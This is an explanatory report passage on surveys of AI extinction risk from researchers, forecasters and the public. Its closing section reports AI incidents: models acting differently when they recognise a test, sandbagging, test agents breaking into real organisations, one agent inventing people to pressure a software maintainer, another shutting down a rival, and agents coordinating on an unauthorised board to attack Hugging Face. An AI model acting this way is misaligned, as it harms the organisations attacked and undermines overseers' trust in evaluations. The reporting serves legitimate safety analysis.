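The median answer to the question that names loss of control was 10% in both 2022 and 2023. The median answer to the general question was lower in those years, and in 2024 it rose to match the other but did not exceed it. Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the general risk can't be lower than the risk from that one cause. No respondent contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts gave each version to a different random group. Still, the pattern resembles the conjunction fallacy in YouGov's poll on the causes of extinction.

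The figures also don't show how likely researchers think extinction itself is. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that respondents may have put little of their probability on extinction and more on severe disempowerment, and that some wrote in other risks. A summary that calls 10% the "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead, even if disempowerment would be almost as bad.

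Many respondents were optimistic about AI overall but still saw a substantial risk of catastrophe. In 2023, 68.3% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. About nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, so the results could greatly overstate concern if worried researchers were much more likely to take part.

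Grace, responding mostly about the 2023 survey, argues that low response rates are normal for surveys of this size. One analysis she cites implies a rate of about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A respectable response rate doesn't make the sample representative, but her other arguments are better. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, and 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page. If people who find extinction far-fetched were leaving in disgust, more of them would have left when the subject came up.

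Some people decline to take part because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation and criticised the way the survey framed its questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems", which is the distraction hypothesis. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this motive is.

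The best evidence against the charge of bias comes from respondents who hadn't thought much about the subject. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, those who had talked about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times at most gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. Committed safety researchers probably do reply more often, but they can't have produced the headline figure, because it stays the same without them. There also can't have been many of them, since only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs.

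But if people who can barely remember thinking about the question give the same median as specialists, that figure probably doesn't rest on special knowledge. It may be what an educated person says when asked for the probability of a frightening but uncertain event. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so more thought at least didn't make the concern go away.

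Other differences in who replied seem to have had little effect or to have lowered the measured level of concern. In 2023 women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as researchers in general, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so this can't have changed the totals much. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher estimates of the risk. A balanced sample might therefore have been slightly more worried.

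These checks apply to the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15%. In 2024 the response rate fell to 10%, which leaves more room for bias, and the median doubled from 5% to 10%. It would be useful to know whether researchers who had given the subject little thought still answered 5% in 2024 or had also moved to 10%.

AI Impacts thinks that its 2024 sample probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the venues the sample was drawn from. It isn't obvious which way this shifts the results, because these staff know more about coming models but also chose to work on them.

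### Do researchers know what they are talking about?

AI Impacts doesn't claim that researchers are good forecasters. Grace points out that they disagree so widely that most of them must be quite wrong, even if their average is good. In 2023 the researchers expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal, and 27 years for it to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize Problems. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) described AI as already answering mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Those problems may be easier than the Millennium Prize Problems, but progress has been faster than the researchers expected.

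The surveyed researchers expected AI to improve at mathematics more slowly than it did, but that doesn't mean they also underestimated the risk of extinction. That risk depends on AI systems' capabilities, what the systems pursue, how well people guard them and how governments react. A researcher who works on image recognition has no particular expertise in the last three.

People who write "5%" may also not mean it. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, respondents gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million would write 0% or 1% and has no reason to choose 5%. That seems right, but the result still shows how easily people's answers about tiny probabilities change.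 She also notes that, as far as she knew, nobody had repeated the finding.

The surveys refute the claim that only outsiders worry about extinction from AI. Thousands of AI researchers put the chance at 5% or more. Whether or not 5% is a sensible estimate, their answers show that they take the risk seriously, because reporting one's own opinion requires no forecasting skill. People used to say that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously, which would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true.

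#### The same number from language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers gave.

The 241 models behind this agreement are not independent, because they learn from overlapping collections of text. Those collections probably include AI Impacts' surveys, the news stories about them and many essays that mention 10%. Kauk also averaged five answers from each model, which reduces the spread a little further. The models' figure is better evidence of what people have written about the risk than of how large the risk is. Someone who asks a chatbot about the risk of human extinction from AI may get the surveys' number and mistake it for a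 second opinion.

### What researchers worry about most

Researchers look far less concerned about extinction in other surveys. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents this result as very different from the story of computer scientists fixated on the long-term threat.

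One survey asks for the probability of catastrophe and the other for the greatest worry, so a researcher could give a 10% chance of catastrophe in the first and name misinformation in the second. The American public shows the same gap between thinking extinction likely and treating it as a priority. AI Impacts' own respondents were also more often concerned about misinformation than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In 2024, 83% of them thought that the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. The figure for AI with badly chosen goals was 46%, which is much lower but still far above 3%.

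Grace criticises the UCL survey for its 4% response rate, for not making clear how it selected the people it invited, and for apparently excluding a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She runs a rival survey, so she has a stake in the comparison, but the low response rate is a weakness. It is unlikely to explain a gap this large, though, and the difference in the surveys' questions is a better explanation.

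#### Faster, slower or the same

Researchers disagree about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asks them which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the future. In 2023, about 35% chose a slower pace, about as many chose a faster one and 27% chose the current one, according to The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers*. A year later, 34% chose slower, 34% faster and 29% the current pace. Support for slowing down didn't grow while the median risk estimate doubled, though the share who wanted a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%.

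In the UCL survey, about four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed (Tech Brew, 2025). Just over half thought AI research would inevitably lead to AGI.

By November 2026, the balance of opinion seemed to have shifted. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The description fits an online survey by the technology news site Cybernews, run from 1 to 9 October, in which 39.2% wanted to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. If this is the same survey, the reported majority combines the first two groups, and "stopping" is a strong word for a temporary pause.

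The survey was also small. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 103 researchers took part, so the majority comes to about 56 people. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower, anywhere from a large minority to almost two-thirds. Cybernews's respondents had written or contributed to papers on AI, including preprints, which don't require peer review, whereas AI Impacts' respondents had all published in selective venues. The rise from 34% to 55% is consistent with opinion hardening after the summer of 2026, but differences in the question or the sample could also explain it.

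Almost half of the Cybernews respondents (48.5%) expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 29.1% expected it to be bad. When asked for the biggest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% named misuse by people, 28.2% named wider effects such as the concentration of power, and 20.4% named misaligned AI. But 63.7% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and about a quarter thought that such AI already existed.

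### Selected groups give higher numbers

In February 2026, before a summit on existential security, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Half of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2033.

The gap between 25% and AI Impacts' 10% could arise because the risk looks greater to those who study it most closely, but the survey can't separate the effect of expertise from that of existing worry. People who think the risk is tiny rarely make a career of preventing it, and few of them would attend such a summit. The wording also differs, because the published summary of the survey's question sets a deadline but doesn't name AI as the cause.

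The audience at Nate Soares's Harvard talk shows how much self-selection can affect survey results. Even before the talk, its average estimate of the risk was three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference largely to who chose to attend, but they also note that the audience picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and that AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

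The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet approached researchers and experts and got 50 answers from the Nordic countries, which Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises. The newspaper asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, before 2050. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors, all at Chalmers University in Gothenburg. They seem unlikely to have evidence that others lack, so colleagues may well influence one another. Some of the other respondents called the risk low and the evidence very weak.

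A third group told the paper that nobody knows enough to give a figure. This is a reasonable answer, but an average can't include it. Almost everyone who sees a question in AI Impacts' surveys answers it, so the people who would rather not guess may be among those who wrote 5%.

### From private estimates to public warnings

On 28 July 2026, employees of companies that build the most advanced models published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The next day there were more than 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

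The signatories are people AI Impacts' surveys tend to miss, so the statement is useful evidence about them. But it is milder than much of the coverage suggested. It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, so someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be needed could sign it. The statement gives no probability of extinction, and the signatures don't show what share of the staff agrees.

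The number of people at AI companies who voice concern publicly has grown more suddenly than anything AI Impacts has measured. Company heads signed the statement on extinction risk from AI in 2023, but in 2026 many ordinary employees also spoke out, and a few sharply criticized their own employers.

Such a wave can grow much faster than the opinions behind it change. Suppose 300 people at a company have privately put the risk at 10% for years, and each will say so once 20 colleagues have. After 20 braver people speak, all 300 can follow within days without anyone changing their estimate. The July signatures and September posts could have come about partly in this way. They could also reflect a real change of mind, since the attack on Hugging Face had given people in the industry new evidence a few weeks earlier.

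Researchers' timelines shortened by 18 years between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, while their estimates of the risk of catastrophe stayed level until 2023 and had risen only modestly by the end of 2024. Their private estimates may well have risen since, but no survey has put the same question to a comparable sample after the events of 2026. AI Impacts could find out by repeating its survey, though those events may make it harder to avoid over-representing worried researchers among the respondents.

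## Forecasts and risk rankings that compare experts with the public

AI Impacts asks researchers for probabilities, while most pollsters ask the public to pick a phrase such as "somewhat likely". Any difference in the results may therefore come from the questions. A fair comparison requires asking both groups the same question at about the same time, which few studies have done.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict events, plans to run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that collect forecasts from experts (including computer scientists, economists and technologists), superforecasters and the general public.

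LEAP's questions are precise enough that its forecasts can be checked against later events, unlike a survey answer such as "very concerned". In the ninth survey, for example, the median expert gave even odds that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

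### A disaster that experts expect more than the public does

In the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median member of the public said 35%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster.

The threshold for deaths is low, since a single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people. The financial threshold is much higher, almost five times the losses from cybercrime that the FBI reported for 2025. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. None of these requires loss of control. If faulty software cut the power to several hospitals and 50 patients died, the event would count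 even if engineers fixed the software the same day.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the event, if it happens at all, would come by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. These results are rough, because the product of two medians may not match a typical expert's answer.

The public may give a lower figure because it expects AI to improve more slowly. In an earlier LEAP survey, forecasters predicted when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. But all three groups expected AI to manage tasks that take three to three and a half hours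 by the end of 2026, so they disagree less about the near future than about later years.

Experts may also know of more ways that software can fail. Someone can give a disaster a lower probability than an expert does and still fear it more.

### If progress is slow, and if it is rapid

LEAP also asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median answers:

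| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Each of these forecasts is conditional on its scenario coming true. The 10% is the chance of catastrophe by 2100 if progress by 2030 is rapid. The overall risk also depends on how likely each scenario is. If someone thought rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress 70%, ignoring everything in between, the overall risk would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2% = 4.4%. Someone who put rapid progress at 80% would get 8.4% from the same forecasts.

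The probabilities that forecasters assign to scenarios can be hard to measure. An early LEAP question asked forecasters to predict what share of panelists would later pick each scenario as the closest to what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then revised its report after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to call progress rapid might be almost certain that the majority won't.

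The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk as roughly five times higher with rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but by 2030 the risk is more than 12 times higher. Speed may not cause the whole difference, because a world with rapid progress might also have fiercer competition or weaker rules. Still, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress adds to the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some thought smaller disasters would serve as warnings and lead governments to act first.

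#### What the public thinks about catastrophe

LEAP's ninth survey included the public, but the Institute's summary gives only the experts' medians for this catastrophe. The public's lower figure for the smaller disaster doesn't mean that it is also less worried than the experts about this one.

The closest public estimate comes from the earlier US survey by Rethink Priorities, which found a median of about 15% for extinction by AI before 2100. This is higher than the experts' 10%, even though extinction is a worse outcome and the 10% assumes rapid progress. The public may therefore be more worried than experts about extinction and less worried about a disaster that kills 50 people. However, the surveys differ in date, sample and wording, and Karger and colleagues' experiment with odds showed that the format of a question can change such answers enormously. The reversal is a reasonable guess,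 but confirming it would require the public's answer to LEAP's own question.

#### Probabilities and shares of people

LEAP's 35% is a probability, so it can't be compared directly with the 33% of Americans who saw a "high risk" of extinction in the ABC poll, which is a share of people. If 100 people all give a disaster a 35% chance, their median forecast is 35%, but none of them would tell a pollster that the disaster is more likely than not. If instead 35 of them are 90% sure it will happen and the other 65 give it a 1% chance, 35% would say it is more likely than not, but the median forecast would be 1%.

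For the same reason, the experts' 10% estimate for a catastrophe doesn't mean that one expert in ten expects it. Most of the experts could think it unlikely.

### The 2022 tournament and what became of it

LEAP's superforecasters gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than its experts did. This is surprising because in the Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4%, while the median AI specialist put it at about 3%. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and rewarded 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The two groups' views moved little closer over those months of argument.

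The specialists might have been right because they knew the subject better, but people who already fear a danger are also more likely to specialise in it. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that both groups might be wrong. He sees the figures as a starting point that lets people in a policy debate say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters.

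The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 short-term tournament questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while specialists had given 24.6%.

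The specialists look better on that measure, but it counts only advances that happened, so someone who gave every possible breakthrough a 99% chance would have beaten both groups. The overall tie is the fairer comparison, and it gives no reason to trust either group's forecasts for 2100 over the other's. Even if one group had clearly won on the 38 short-term questions, it might not be any better at judging the chance of extinction.

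Superforecasters now seem at least as likely as experts to expect rapid progress and serious accidents. LEAP and the tournament have different participants and questions, so comparing them doesn't show that individual forecasters changed their minds. The summary of the ninth survey gives no superforecaster medians for the larger catastrophe, so the old disagreement about extinction may persist.

### How specialists rank the risks

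In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of the many risks from AI are most serious, a comparison that forecasts about one disaster can't provide. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries, 214 of whom took part in all three rounds between September and November 2025.

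The study covered 24 risks, and the specialists rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no extra precautions, and once assuming that they would take cost-effective ones.

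Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by average severity, so one risk can rank above another even if it is less likely to be catastrophic. For example, a risk with 20 points on catastrophic (5) and 80 on minor (2) averages 2.6. A risk with 10 points on catastrophic, 50 on severe (4) and 40 on substantial (3) averages 3.7, although it is half as likely to be catastrophic.

The table shows the top five, along with misalignment, which ranked lower. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

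| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe, no extra precautions | With cost-effective precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |
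| AI misalignment | Below 3.44 | About 17% | 9% |

The top five are practically tied, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The order within that group therefore means little.

#### Where loss of control stood

Loss of control was not one of the 24 risks, so the study gives no figure for it. The specialists judged parts of it under several headings. "Misalignment" covered AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes, perhaps by deceiving them or seeking power. "Dangerous capabilities" included AI's ability to copy itself, but also harm from people misusing AI. Passive loss of control came under "loss of human agency".

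Misalignment is the closest match. It missed the top five, although the specialists thought it about as likely to cause a catastrophe as competition between developers, and more likely than false information, which did make the top five.

The specialists disagreed about misalignment partly because they disagreed about what AI is. Some wrote that AI systems had already shown they could deceive people. Others replied that AI has no true goals or sentience, and that any harm comes from values that people put into it. The objection about sentience is weak because misalignment doesn't require it. The point about values is stronger, but developers could put harmful values into a system by accident.

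#### What "catastrophic" meant

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts see a one-in-five chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions" within five years. The figure matches the underlying study's 21.5%, but the description could mislead because an outcome could count as catastrophic even if nobody died. On MIT FutureTech's published scale, more than a million deaths would qualify, but so would $100 billion in financial losses or a global loss of privacy. The study doesn't show how much of the 21.5% involved deaths.

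The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Adding up these figures would be a mistake because one disaster could count under several risks. For example, a cyberattack by a misaligned system that a company released too early in a race with its rivals might count under three or four.

These specialists also seem more worried than LEAP's experts. The rough calculation from LEAP gave about a 15% chance by 2031 of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The Delphi panel gave a higher chance by 2030 to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though its threshold for deaths was far higher. Part of the gap may arise because the Delphi study included intangible harms and used means, which a few very high answers can raise. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may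 be unusually concerned about it. They note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030 for a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people.

The study included no members of the public, so it can't directly compare their priorities with the specialists'. When the specialists chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk. Hacking also ranked first among the harms Americans rated in the ABC poll. The public and specialists may therefore agree more about which dangers rank highest than about how likely they are.

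### Jobs, bias and regulation

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups on more everyday matters, using the Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States. Pew found the experts among the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences. It weighted the public sample to match the adult population but couldn't weight the expert sample, because nobody has reliable figures on who AI experts are.

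56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the country over the next 20 years, while 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected it to benefit them personally. These gaps are unsurprising because many of the experts earn their living from AI.

The public was also much more worried than experts about jobs in general, but experts were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. The two groups gave almost the same answers on bias, false information and regulation.

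The first three rows of the table show median forecasts from LEAP. The rest show the share of Pew respondents who gave each answer.

| Question | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an AI event kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% | 35% | Wide; experts more worried |
| When AI will succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2037 | Wide; experts expect it sooner |
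| Length of software task AI will manage by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | Narrow |
| AI will have a positive impact on the US | 56% | 17% | Wide; public more pessimistic |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | Wide; public more pessimistic |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% | Wide; experts more pessimistic |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% | Wide; public more worried |
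| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | Narrow |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% | None |
| More worried that government will regulate too little than too much | 56% | About 60% | Narrow |

The gap between the public and AI researchers is also narrow on machine consciousness. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues found that the two groups gave fairly similar dates for when AI would have subjective experience.

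Experts' views also differ by gender and employer. In Pew's survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%. Six in ten university experts had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies.

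Experts expect more good from AI than the public does, but they also think a deadly accident is more likely. One possible explanation is that experts expect AI to become more powerful, and sooner, than the public does, and a more powerful technology can do more good and more harm. This explanation is uncertain because the two surveys were nearly two years apart and chose their experts differently. It suggests that people who trust AI less than experts do may still underestimate what could go wrong.

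## What tests and incidents say about loss of control

Forecasters estimate how likely a catastrophe is by some distant year, while engineers who assess a particular AI system ask what it can do, what it tends to do, what it has access to, and which safeguards would stop it. For example, an AI agent working inside a bank might be able to move money to another account but try this only once in a million tasks, have no password for the payments system, and need a clerk's approval for every transfer. The risk goes up if any of these changes for the worse, such as when the clerk starts approving transfers without reading them.

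The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the problem in nearly the same way, except that its third condition, a deployment that gives the system an opportunity, covers both access and safeguards. The nations at Britain's 2023 AI summit commissioned the series, but the experts who write it have full discretion over its content, according to Bengio and colleagues. Some experts call loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to matter, according to a summary of the report by ASIS, an association of security professionals. The report also raises a concern that doesn't depend on misalignment. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report warns that when agents work more independently, people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

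In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far "by a significant margin", but also said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. hugobowne's summary, *Section 4a*, quotes both statements. Both can be true because risk depends on what a model can do as well as what it tends to do. Suppose an older model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000 and does $100 of damage each time, an average of 10 cents per task. A newer model that misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 but does $10,000 of damage each time averages a dollar per task.

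### Where consciousness comes into developers' assessments

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims, none of which is about consciousness. They cover what the models could do without anyone noticing, how misaligned they are, whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, whether the company has considered the right threats, and whether somebody could make a model misaligned on purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames four kinds of misaligned behaviour, also not about consciousness: cheating to earn rewards, persisting with tasks that seem impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals.

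Anthropic studies its models' possible interests separately from their alignment. The abstract of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document that describes the model's tests, lists a "model welfare report" apart from the alignment assessment. The way the two companies organise their work means that their warnings about loss of control are not evidence that their models feel anything, though it doesn't prove that consciousness is irrelevant to the risk.

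The eight claims aren't equally reassuring. Anthropic thinks it "very unlikely" that it has missed severe misalignment affecting its models' behaviour generally. If it had, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. Preventing such harm therefore depends heavily on detecting misalignment in tests.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI studied its effects in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take covert actions such as withholding information or secretly breaking a rule. Across a wide range of tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers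 edited the reasoning to remove these statements, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement therefore came from recognising the test, so the models might behave less well in ordinary use.

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were learning to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic conceded in its August report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also said a model could "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, to improve its chances of release.

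Evaluation awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A model might hide bad behaviour because it suspects a test, or attack a target more readily because it thinks the target is fictional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Attacking a real company in the belief that it is simulated is a different kind of failure from attacking it knowingly, though the company suffers the same break-in.

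### The British institute's 122 runs

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had a similar incident. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, investigators reviewed 122 runs in which agents based on seven models worked on hacking challenges in simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no real-world harm.

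| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The nine runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds are not independent cases. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. The nine runs are a fifth of the total, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often the model goes out of bounds in general.

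The conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. It hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because this had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI still doesn't know when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and calls the evidence mixed.

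### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, rated the alignment risk from Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, as very low and found no new cause for concern in Opus 5. Three weeks later, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk to low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the new rating to greater uncertainty after the hacking incidents, so the change does not reflect a measured increase in risk. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* mentions a test in which several agents competed in a shared workspace and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

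The rating was still low in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. The model had the best score so far on the company's automated audit of behaviour. Anthropic had also added impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents to its alignment tests, although *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the testing still has limits. But in tests of agents without the safeguards used in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model the company evaluated. Those tests concern misuse by people, so the result doesn't contradict the rating. Still, a reader who saw only the rating wouldn't learn about that result or know whether "low" meant one in a hundred or one in a million.

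Anthropic is also assessing its own models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on LessWrong, argues that an earlier "very low" rating was more confident than the tests justified, without claiming that the model was unsafe. Anthropic's change of rating lends that criticism some support.

Outside reviews help with this problem, but only partly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published two reviews of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR kept its conclusions. METR had extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI that does AI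 research. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up METR's position as doubting the report's methods while accepting that the risk is low.

### The Hugging Face attack in the press and in the reports

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep the agents off the internet. They got online anyway, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI published its findings, and METR published an independent investigation with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

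The Los Angeles Times wrote that "a swarm of 700 AI agents" had hacked a rival company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also puts the number at about 700. An agent here is one running copy of a model with a task to do, so these were not 700 different AI systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents on the board joined the attack, which is more than half of that group but at most a few per cent of all the agents launched.

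Some of the agents called themselves a "swarm". OpenAI says the agents were not a perfectly coherent intelligence, because they got in one another's way and some refused to take part.

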